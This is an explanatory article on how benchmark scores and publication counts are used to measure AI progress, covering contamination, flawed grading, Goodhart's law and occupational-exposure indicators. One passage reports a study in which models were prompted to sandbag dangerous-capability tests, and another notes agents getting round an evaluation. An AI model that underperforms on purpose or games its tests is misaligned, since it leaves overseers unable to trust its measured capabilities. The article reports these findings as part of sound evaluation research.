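# Benchmark scores and benchmark publication counts as measures of AI progress

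## Which measures of AI progress are built on benchmarks?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. People who want to know how fast AI is advancing usually look at benchmarks. Most follow the scores. If the best system answered 60% of a test's questions last year and the best one now answers 80%, AI has presumably got better at something. Others count the papers and other documents that mention each benchmark. That count measures research activity, though readers sometimes treat it as a measure of progress too.

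### What a benchmark consists of

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a problem that defines what the system must predict, a dataset split into training and test portions, a metric that scores the system's answers, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by score. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998. The problem is to name the digit in a grey image. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images labelled correctly. For some years Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept the leaderboard on his personal website, where the February 1999 entries ranged from 12% error for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks. The best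 methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, or some 13 mistakes in 10,000, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

A benchmark's state of the art (SOTA) is the best result anyone has reported on it up to a given date. Benchmarks for language models often have no training portion. MMLU, for instance, is a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Developers train a model on whatever text they have and then test it on the questions.

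A score is a fact about one system and one test set. Suppose a system f faces n test items, where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ its correct answer, and ℓ the penalty that the metric assigns to a wrong answer. The score, in the form of an average error, is

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If each wrong digit gets a penalty of 1 and each right one gets 0, the average penalty is the share of the MNIST test images that the system gets wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for inferring from this share the error the system would make on new images of the same kind. The system must be independent of the test images, which rules out training on them; the images must be independent draws from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them.

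Even then, the conclusion applies only to other images like those in the test. A capability is what a system can do across a range of tasks and conditions, beyond the items of one test. The capability of reading handwriting, for example, includes reading joined-up figures, smudged forms and crooked photographs, whereas every digit in MNIST is centred and scaled to a standard size. Inferring a capability from a score requires further assumptions about how well the test represents the task and whether the result would hold on other tests of that task.

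People who quote a benchmark score as evidence of capability are using it as a proxy for something they cannot measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because no definite metric exists for something as abstract as mathematical ability. *Datasets* argues that the statement "the state-of-the-art accuracy for image classification is 95%" cannot be true or false, because the number depends so heavily on which images are in the test.

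### Four numbers that people confuse

Discussions of benchmark progress conflate several numbers. One is the state of the art, the best score so far, which can rise or stay the same but cannot fall.

Another measure is the publication count, the number of papers or other documents that mention or use the benchmark in a given period. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of animals and vehicles. The count came from Papers With Code, a public database that linked papers to benchmark results. It shows how popular CIFAR-10 was but not how well any system classifies the images. Some analysts use such counts to measure research intensity, which is a benchmark's share of all the documents counted.

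The number of new benchmarks describes a field rather than any one test. It may rise because systems have outgrown the old tests or because researchers have taken up a new topic, and a new benchmark may go unused. In the AIhub interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), the sociologist Bernard Koch described research communities that kept creating their own datasets but preferred to borrow datasets from other tasks.

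The last measure is the number of new record results, meaning results that beat the previous best. This number doesn't show how much scores improved, because ten records may add half a point in total and a single record may add twenty. It also doesn't track the number of papers. The contributor rules of *AI metrics*, a collection of benchmark results on GitHub, note that one paper will often yield several measurements on several metrics, while many papers that use a benchmark set no record.

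An invented reading test shows how far apart the four can drift. Its best score stood at 84% when the first year began.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score at the end of the year | 86% | 94% |
| Documents that mention the test | 300 | 210 |
| New reading benchmarks created | 3 | 9 |
| New records on the test | 8 | 1 |

In year 1, eight teams set new records one after another, raising the top score by two points in total. In year 2, one company released a much stronger model that raised it by another eight points, and nobody beat that score. Some researchers concluded that the test was no longer very useful, so they built harder ones and stopped writing about it. Someone who counted only documents and new records would report that the field was in decline, although the systems improved four times as much on this test in year 2 as in year 1.

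### How benchmarks became the yardstick

Shared test data go back to the early 1960s. Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and used them to test methods that other laboratories had proposed. One of these methods, by Bledsoe and Browning, had a reported accuracy of 78.4% on hand-printed characters but scored 19.6% on the shared data, according to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024). Highleyman then offered to mail the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and postage, but warned that the set was incomplete and should serve only as a temporary standard.

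The practice became general only after a funding crisis. In the 1960s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. The laboratories delivered far less than they promised, and in the 1970s they lost much of the money. When the DARPA programme manager Charles Wayne restarted funding in 1986, he did so under what became known as the common task framework. As Liberman (2016) describes it in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, a formal metric and shared training data define the task, and researchers join an open competition to compare approaches. A neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, prepared the test data and ran the evaluations, so no team evaluated its own work. One early product was TIMIT, a dataset of 6,300 utterances by 630 speakers, first released on CD-ROM in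 December 1988.

Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, argue that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Funders could now see for themselves whether a project was on course. Researchers complained about being back in first grade, but some who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Evaluation sections were unusual in language-processing papers in the early 1990s but had become the norm a decade later.

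DARPA used the framework to find out whether a team was getting better at the task it was funded to work on. A score on an agreed test measures this almost directly. The score becomes a risky proxy when people use it to judge something broader than the task.

ImageNet extended the method to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The full ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs, but the benchmark usually called ImageNet is a yearly contest that ran from 2010 to 2017 and used a subset of 1,000 categories. Deep networks proved effective in the contest, and according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, the benchmark supported steady improvement for nearly a decade.

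A genuine benchmark record can still be of little use. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a model that would predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. A team passed that mark in 2009 with a blend of 104 algorithms. Orr and Kang report that Netflix paid the prize but never deployed the winning system because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort, which the leaderboard did not measure.

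### Where the trackers came from

Before 2017, anyone comparing AI progress across fields had to gather results from separate lists, such as those kept by Rodrigo Benenson for computer vision, Gabriel Synnaeve for speech recognition, and the Swedish Computer Chess Association for chess. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, merged these and several other collections into one public notebook. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) organizes the notebook in three layers. A problem is an important category of task, such as image classification. A metric is one way to measure progress on a problem, usually with a test dataset attached, and a measurement is the score of a particular system at a particular time. Some problems were first listed without a metric, and a chart of benchmark scores leaves out anything that nobody has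 yet worked out how to test.

EFF wanted the notebook to separate hype from real progress and to show which kinds of AI it should start to engage with on legal, political and safety grounds. The notebook has not been updated since 2017, but its data was reused in the AI Index, an annual statistical report that began at Stanford University in November of that year. Stanford News (2017) reported that EFF was among the Index's data suppliers. *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separated measures of "volume of activity", the "how much" of the field, such as conference attendance and venture investment, from measures of "technical performance", the "how good".

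Papers With Code, a database run by Facebook's AI research group, combined both kinds of measure for individual benchmarks. Users could look up the best score on a test and see which papers had used it. Koch and his colleagues used the database to study about 130 research communities and tens of thousands of papers. Koch told AIhub they found that work had been concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets since 2015. The database closed in July 2025.

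### What the AI Index counts now

The latest edition, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), still covers activity and performance in separate chapters. The performance chapter calls benchmarks "key indicators of technical progress". To put different tests on one chart, the Index expresses each year's best model score as a percentage of a human baseline, so 105% means 5% above that baseline. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the best score in the report is 66.3% and the human baseline is roughly 72%, so the best model reaches about 92% of the baseline.

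The scores come from leaderboards, public repositories and the companies' own papers and blog posts. Stanford HAI assumes that company-reported results are accurate, which is a large assumption because the same chapter describes independent tests in which models did worse than their developers had reported. Stanford HAI also acknowledges that the chart covers only tasks suited to structured evaluation.

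Stanford HAI counts AI publications using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly records, and an automatic classifier that sorts computer science papers by title and abstract. By this count, English-language AI publications rose from roughly 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, when they made up 40.9% of all computer science publications in the catalogue. Stanford HAI treats the count as a long-run signal of research activity and notes that it does not measure quality. The total is broken down by topic, such as computer vision or robotics, and not by benchmark, so it does not show which benchmarks researchers are working on.

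The same chapter includes indicators that moved in different directions. In 2024 AI publications grew by 6.3%, but the number of notable new models, which the research group Epoch AI selects by hand, fell from 119 to 98. It fell again to 95 in 2025. A model can qualify for Epoch AI's list by achieving a state-of-the-art result, among other ways, so the number of models on the list is loosely related to the number of record results. Meanwhile the best scores kept rising, with the top result on OSWorld going from roughly 12% to 66.3%. Anyone who measured progress by the model count alone would have thought that AI was slowing down.

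### Who uses these numbers

Governments use benchmarks to monitor AI. The European Commission runs a monitoring service, AI Watch, that follows the development, uptake and impact of AI for Europe. *AI research* (2021), a Commission notice about a study by its own researchers and several universities, described beating existing benchmarks as the major indicator of innovation in AI research. The notice added that as a benchmark becomes more influential, more careers and project funding may depend on doing well on it. Funders still use scores much as DARPA did, but a score may now decide a researcher's career as well as a programme's funding.

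Forecasters need benchmarks to make predictions that can be checked, such as that a system will pass a stated score by a stated date. Miles Brundage published specific AI forecasts in early 2017 so that others could check them. He counted the EFF project and the AI Index among the signs that people were taking this kind of work more seriously.

Labour economists derive AI exposure scores by matching progress on benchmarks to the abilities that occupations require. These scores estimate how far AI bears on the tasks or abilities of an occupation. They require stronger assumptions than other measures built on benchmarks, because a benchmark result has to represent an ability, and that ability has to represent part of a job.

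## How well does a benchmark score stand for a capability?

Anyone who treats benchmark scores as a sign of progress assumes that a system which does well on the test can also do the work. Suppose a system solves 90% of the problems in a test of software repair. To conclude that it can repair software, a reader has to accept five more claims:

1. The problems are a fair sample of software repair.
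2. The scoring accepts correct repairs and rejects wrong ones.
3. The system has not already seen the problems or their solutions.
4. Conditions in the test resemble those in which people would use the system.
5. The testers ran the system in a way that shows what it can do.

All of these errors affect the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. A leaked answer key makes a system look better than it is and a faulty key usually makes it look worse, so a score is neither an upper nor a lower limit on capability.

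### What the items sample

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". In 12.3% of cases, all the test items came from data that happened to be at hand, and in another 27.0%, some of them did. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

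Benchmark items taken from a convenient source keep the characteristics of that source. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a good AIME score would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers, which give these models trouble.

How well a benchmark score stands for a capability depends on which capability someone claims it measures. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, to be a generally valid test of solving such problems. They are less comfortable when people cite it as a test of logical reasoning, which covers far more than these problems do.

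### Tests that reject correct answers

The best-documented scoring faults are in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark made from resolved bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if the repaired code passes tests it cannot see. Some of the original problems were impossible to solve as written, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each problem. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that passed the review. AI developers soon quoted scores on it in most major model releases.

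By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

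In one problem, taken from a code-checking tool called pylint, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The bug report doesn't mention that name, so a programmer who fixes the bug correctly but calls the function something else will fail. In another problem, the original fix dealt with three separate bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

The 59.4% is a share of the hard problems that OpenAI audited, not of the whole benchmark, as people sometimes misquote it. It comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A system that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84%, not far above the 80.9% record. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore on problems with tests that a correct repair could fail.

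OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of 731 tasks. Eight months later, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reported an audit that repaired or retired 480 of them. Some of the old tasks were graded incorrectly, and the old setup also let agents get round the evaluation, which inflates scores. On the cleaned-up version, frontier systems solve almost every task.

Physics benchmarks have had similar flaws. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six, which found flawed items or flawed grading in every one. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol Max had a reported score of 32.29% but averaged over 87% on the problems the experts kept. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the problems they kept may also be easier than the rest. Still, the 32.29% score is not a reliable measure of how much physics the model can do.

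### Questions the system has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a system's training data. It is hard to avoid when both the test and the training text come from the public internet. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, the college-level test, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, appear in one large corpus of web text. But finding a question in a corpus doesn't prove that a model has memorized the answer.

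OpenAI looked for evidence that models had already seen SWE-bench Verified tasks by testing whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could reproduce task details. GPT-5 was given the details of each task and up to 15 turns to elicit them from the model being tested, and a third model judged how much that model had revealed. All three tested models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. Gemini returned the changed expression and its surrounding details when given little more than a task's identification number.

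OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it in training. The probing shows exposure on particular tasks but doesn't measure how many points that exposure adds. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect by excluding the contaminated cases. This lowered the success rates of the ten best submissions to SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% of their value, which would take a score of 75% down to about 66%. On tasks that should take a person one to four hours, all ten lost more than 20%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark in several programming languages, the largest overall drop was 55.9%.

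A cleaner way to measure the effect is to write a new version of the test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote the problems without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a set number of steps to solve, so that the spread of difficulty would match GSM8K's. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped any problem on which the answers differed. They then discarded more problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K.

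This kind of comparison is misleading if the new problems are harder, so the researchers checked whether they were. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models whose training data did not include GSM8K, because the models or their data predated it, also did about equally well on both sets.

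The models with the largest drops scored about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, whereas the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more, as one would expect if they had partly memorized it. But even the models that dropped most could do some of the arithmetic. Phi-2 dropped by 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems.

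Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the best models held up. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model showed no drop and it seems unlikely that Mistral would have cleaned the data for that model alone. Newer evidence also fits the second explanation. *VeRA* (2026) reports tests of 16 models on new versions of existing problems, and accuracy clearly fell only on AIME problems, which are both hard and widely circulated.

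#### Does contamination change the ranking?

If every model has memorized the same amount, all scores go up and the order stays the same. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this on 47 public models and four benchmarks. For each model they took

(accuracy on original items − accuracy on paraphrased items) − the same gap for a clean model.

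The researchers subtract the clean model's gap because a paraphrase can make an item harder for every model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. The measure averaged 18.7 points for models deliberately trained on test items and was close to zero for models trained only on legitimate material.

The 47 models ranked almost the same on paraphrased and newly generated items as on the original ones, with correlations of 0.997 and 0.972 respectively. A simulation suggested that some models would need an unfair advantage of about 16 points for the order to change much.

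These are older models, though, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers recent releases and 20 benchmarks, and finds that some base models (models that have not yet had their final rounds of training) can reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that are not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. That rule is harsh, since a model might have solved a leaked problem anyway. Even so, Xiao and Cheng's result probably shouldn't be assumed to hold for models released in late 2026.

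Even if contamination leaves the ranking of models unchanged, it can distort measures of progress by adding its own upward trend to the scores. A benchmark's problems cannot be in the training data of a model trained before the benchmark came out, but they may appear many times in the data of a model trained three years later. Some developers now correct for this. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened several SWE-bench sets for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspect problems out of its headline scores.

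### From the test to the job

Programmers usually give a coding agent a bug that nobody has fixed yet, in a codebase that no benchmark includes. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a test closer to this situation, with newer bug reports from many more projects than SWE-bench Verified. The best result on the new test was 19.25%, compared with 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on both have since changed, and the gap could have several causes, since the new problems may be harder as well as unfamiliar.

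A comparison within the new test provides stronger evidence. The best agent solved 22.96% of the problems from projects that SWE-bench also uses, but only 18.89% of those from other projects, even though these were generally smaller and simpler. All the problems were new, so memorized fixes probably don't explain the gap. Developers may have tuned their agents to SWE-bench's dozen projects, which are widely used for testing.

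*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, describes a 2019 study in which an image classifier identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the positive training images also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and the classifier had learned to detect the tube. Its performance dropped by more than 20% once the researchers removed the images with drains. The diagnosis is most useful to doctors before they insert a drain.

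Few benchmarks closely resemble real working conditions. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-language request, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. An artificial task can still be informative, but someone has to show that success on it carries over to real work. Tests built from paid work partly avoid this problem.

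### How the testers ran the system

Even a perfect test can give the wrong result if the testers run the system badly. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the standard software for running GSM8K cut off every answer after 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Some models had not finished reasoning by then, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,000. Under the old limit, a model that could do the arithmetic but needed more tokens to write it out would have scored badly.

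A score also depends on how many attempts the system gets. A system with an even chance of solving each problem on any attempt has an average score of 50%. If the testers allow four independent attempts and count a problem as solved when at least one succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. In the physics audit, GPT-5.6-Sol scored above 90% on every corrected set under this rule. The four-attempt score is more relevant where answers are easy to check, but the single-attempt average is the better guide for someone who needs a reliable answer and can't tell which of the four is right.

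Readers often can't find out what the testers did. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study that found only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results. No more than ten had results from several runs or reported statistical significance.

A system may also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. In 2024, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. They were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that models do this unprompted. But it does mean that a low score is weak evidence that a system can't do something, unless the testers have tried hard to get it to succeed. A high score is more reliable evidence of capability if the problems are new and the grading is sound.

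### Can any benchmark measure general ability?

The five claims can at least be checked when the ability is as definite as fixing bugs in Python. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that the inference cannot work for general abilities such as "language understanding" or "visual understanding". Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. He finds rooms of arbitrarily grouped objects and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that a benchmark of general ability is also an arbitrary collection that leaves out the rest of the world, and that adding more tasks won't fix this.

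Their argument rests partly on how benchmark tasks are chosen. GLUE, a 2018 benchmark for general language understanding, began with an informal survey of colleagues that produced about 30 proposals. Its makers narrowed these down largely on practical grounds such as licensing, data format and whether systems still had room to improve. The remaining tasks all involve single English sentences or pairs of texts. The selection was not based on a theory of what language understanding consists of, so nobody can say what share of it the tasks cover.

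Benchmark data also reflect where they were collected. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images whose origin researchers could trace came from the United States, and a wedding or a jar of spice looks different elsewhere. Scores don't show how serious an error is. Raji and colleagues quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who said that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat will want 99% or more.

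In this position paper, Raji and colleagues dispute the claim that benchmarks can measure general capabilities. They accept that benchmarks are useful for concrete, well-defined tasks, but for anything broader they recommend other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing its components one at a time. Companies have made claims of the kind the paper disputes. In 2021, Microsoft called its model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, a milestone toward general AI.

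A benchmark doesn't have to cover a whole capability if performance on it correlates with performance on other tasks. Similarly, no exam covers its whole subject, but results in one exam often predict results in another. Raji and colleagues are right that the GLUE paper gave no reason to expect such a correlation, but researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on whether it exists.

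In a review in the proceedings of the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Eriksson and colleagues started from the paper by Raji and colleagues and followed citations to about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024. They sorted the criticisms in these publications into nine groups. Raji and colleagues focus mostly on what a dataset can represent, while much of what the review adds is about the people who build, choose and report benchmarks. For example, companies use scores in their marketing, and a benchmark can become standard simply because a popular model was released with it. One study found that only 9 of 30 models came with any report of how much their training data overlapped with the test.

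Eriksson and colleagues also worry that a flawed score can now have legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. This concern was less pressing in 2021. However, their review deliberately collected papers that criticize benchmarks, so it covers the possible problems well but is a poor guide to how common they are.

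### When the score becomes the target

Many of these complaints are instances of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

To see how the law applies to benchmarks, one can think of a score S as the sum of two parts:

S = C + T

A benchmark score reflects both a system's capability and what the system gains from features of the particular test, such as leaked items, a familiar question format or lenient grading. As long as nobody is trying to raise the score, differences between systems will mostly reflect capability. Once a high score brings customers, funding or publications, developers look for ways to raise it, and it is often easier to gain from the test's features than to improve capability.

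This can happen without cheating. A team that trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best score has selected for both parts at once. Bean and colleagues make the same point about whole research communities, where methods that suit a popular benchmark survive and others disappear. Cheating also occurs, as when the Chinese technology company Baidu broke the rules of the ImageNet contest in 2015 to get a better result.

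Zhang and colleagues used the new arithmetic problems in GSM1k to observe T directly. They tested several little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. Many did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the researchers concluded that these models' high scores came mainly from gaming the benchmark. They found much less of this in the well-known models.

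C can keep rising even when Goodhart's law applies. Pressure on a score usually raises both parts, but their shares of the increase can't be determined from the score alone.

### Why scores on different tests agree

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which there would be no particular reason to expect if scores depended mostly on factors specific to each test. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks ranked the models identically. Agreement was nearly as high between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as between tests of the same kind.

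Competition on leaderboards has also accompanied real advances, as even Raji and colleagues grant. They write that the deep learning movement would not have been possible without ImageNet, and that results on GLUE first showed how well BERT, a breakthrough in language modelling, performed. Those methods later worked well far beyond the two benchmarks.

Several researchers have asked whether a single common factor underlies the scores. They usually use principal component analysis, which puts every benchmark on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This weighted sum is called the first component. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the technique to 19 models with results on five benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. The equivalent figure in human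 intelligence testing is typically 40–60%.

Other samples give lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a related method and reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explains about half of the variance in a more varied collection of benchmarks from 2023 onwards.

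Part of this agreement comes from the choice of models. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on any test, so a sample that spans many years produces high correlations almost automatically. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. This may mean that models have begun to specialize, but the later group contains only four models, too few to tell.

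A common factor in benchmark scores may also be something other than an ability, such as model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the dominant factor looked like a proxy for model size. When Kearns modelled size separately, that factor disappeared and several more specific capabilities emerged. These capabilities predicted scores on benchmarks outside the analysis better than earlier methods did.

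Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and compared six possible structures. The one that predicted held-out answers with the smallest average error treats each answer as

a × g + b × f + error,

where g is the model's general level, f is its level on that one benchmark, and the weights a and b differ from item to item. So the general factor is real enough as a statistical pattern, but each benchmark also measures something of its own. Who had submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. That presumably reflects differences in training and documentation, and perhaps in how hard people had worked on the leaderboard.

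Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer who improves it gets gains everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but improve together because developers pay for training data in every area that customers care about. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI sees a hint of the contingent world in its second, much weaker component, on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out as relatively good at acting as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern matches what Anthropic seemed to be working on.

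In a deep world, a high score on mathematics and coding would be good evidence about tasks that no benchmark includes, but in a contingent world it would be evidence only about the kinds of task that developers had trained for, which may leave out much of what people do at work. The correlations justify more confidence in a ranking of models that several tests share than in one based on a single test, which is why some scales combine benchmarks. But they can't show that a score of 90% means what it appears to mean, because adding ten points to every model's score would leave the correlations unchanged.

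Epoch AI suggests testing models on an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill, to see whether the models that lead on other benchmarks also lead there. But it is hard to know which skills are unusual for a model when its developer doesn't disclose the training data.

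## How is a count of publications turned into an indicator?

One attraction of counting the documents that mention a benchmark is that the count isn't changed by leaked questions, faulty grading or extra attempts, all of which change a system's score. To turn a raw count into an indicator, someone has to choose an archive to search, adjust for differences in how much is published each year, and decide which abilities each benchmark represents.

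*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) is the most complete attempt to turn publication counts into an indicator. It aimed to identify the occupations that AI research was most likely to affect. The paper counted documents on 328 benchmarks, converted the counts into research intensities for 14 cognitive abilities, and combined these with the abilities that 119 occupations require to give each occupation an AI exposure score.

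The same team described earlier versions of the method in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, 2020) and in a working paper, *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2020). These papers supply mathematics missing from the 2021 article.

### Why the researchers counted documents

In 2018, Felten, Raj and Seamans had already used benchmark scores to estimate AI exposure. They took results from the EFF notebook and fitted a straight line to the progress on each benchmark. Tolan and colleagues object that progress often comes in jumps, which happen at different points on different benchmarks, so the slopes are not comparable.

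Scores from different benchmarks are also hard to compare because their units differ. Suppose the best score in a video game doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 points in the same year that the best translation system goes from 28 to 30 on a scale that ends at 100. These numbers don't show which field advanced further. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call such scores "incommensurate" and consider it meaningless to combine them. Even a single benchmark can have several metrics. Tolan and colleagues plot three for COCO, a set of everyday photographs in which systems must find and label objects.

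Publication counts use the same unit, a document, in every field, so counts for a video game and a translation test can be added together. But the counts leave out all information about results. A paper that reports a failure on a benchmark counts as much as one that sets a record, and so does a blog post about either.

Comparing scores with human baselines, as Stanford HAI does, is another way to get a common scale, but it would have required a baseline for each of the 328 benchmarks. Tolan and colleagues also give two reasons, unrelated to units, for distrusting scores. One system may excel at language and another at vision, with no known way to combine the two, and it is often unclear whether a gain came from better methods or from more data and computing power. These criticisms are fair, but counts don't solve either problem, so the case for counting documents rests mainly on comparability.

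### From documents to shares

The documents came from AITopics, an archive of AI-related papers, news and posts kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. A program called NewsFinder collects them automatically. For each benchmark, Tolan and colleagues took the number of hits in every year, divided it by that year's total so that all the benchmarks together made up 100%, and averaged the yearly shares over a period. In symbols, the intensity of benchmark i is

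bᵢ = (1/T) × Σₜ (nᵢₜ / Nₜ)

where nᵢₜ is the benchmark's number of hits in year t, Nₜ is the number of hits for all 328 benchmarks in that year, and T is the number of years. The researchers call the full list of 328 values the vector b.

Dividing by the yearly total stops the growth of AI publishing from making every benchmark look more popular each year. It also means that a year with few hits counts as much as one with many when the shares are averaged. Suppose a benchmark has 100 of 1,000 hits in one year and 200 of 10,000 in the next. Its shares are 10% and 2%, so its average intensity is 6%, although it accounts for only 2.7% of all hits over both years. Its share fell while its number of hits doubled, so shares can mislead anyone who reads them as counts.

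The average intensities that Tolan and colleagues publish for the 328 benchmarks add up to about 1, so each is a share of the hits on these benchmarks, not of all AI research. The game of Go has 17.3% of the hits, UCI (an online library of datasets rather than a single test) has 9.4% and MNIST has 6.3%. Seven entries account for half of the total, and about 50 have a share of zero.

Some of these shares are hard to believe. DRIVE, a small set of photographs of the retina, has 5.0% of the hits, while ImageNet has 2.9%. MR, a collection of film reviews, has 4.2%. An obvious explanation is that some of the documents contain the verb "drive" or use "MR" to mean magnetic resonance. Tolan and colleagues don't list their search terms or describe a check for false matches. Go may have the same problem. The line the researchers fitted to its share starts at about 19% in 2008 and slopes slightly downwards,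 even though a program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 and the press covered the match heavily.

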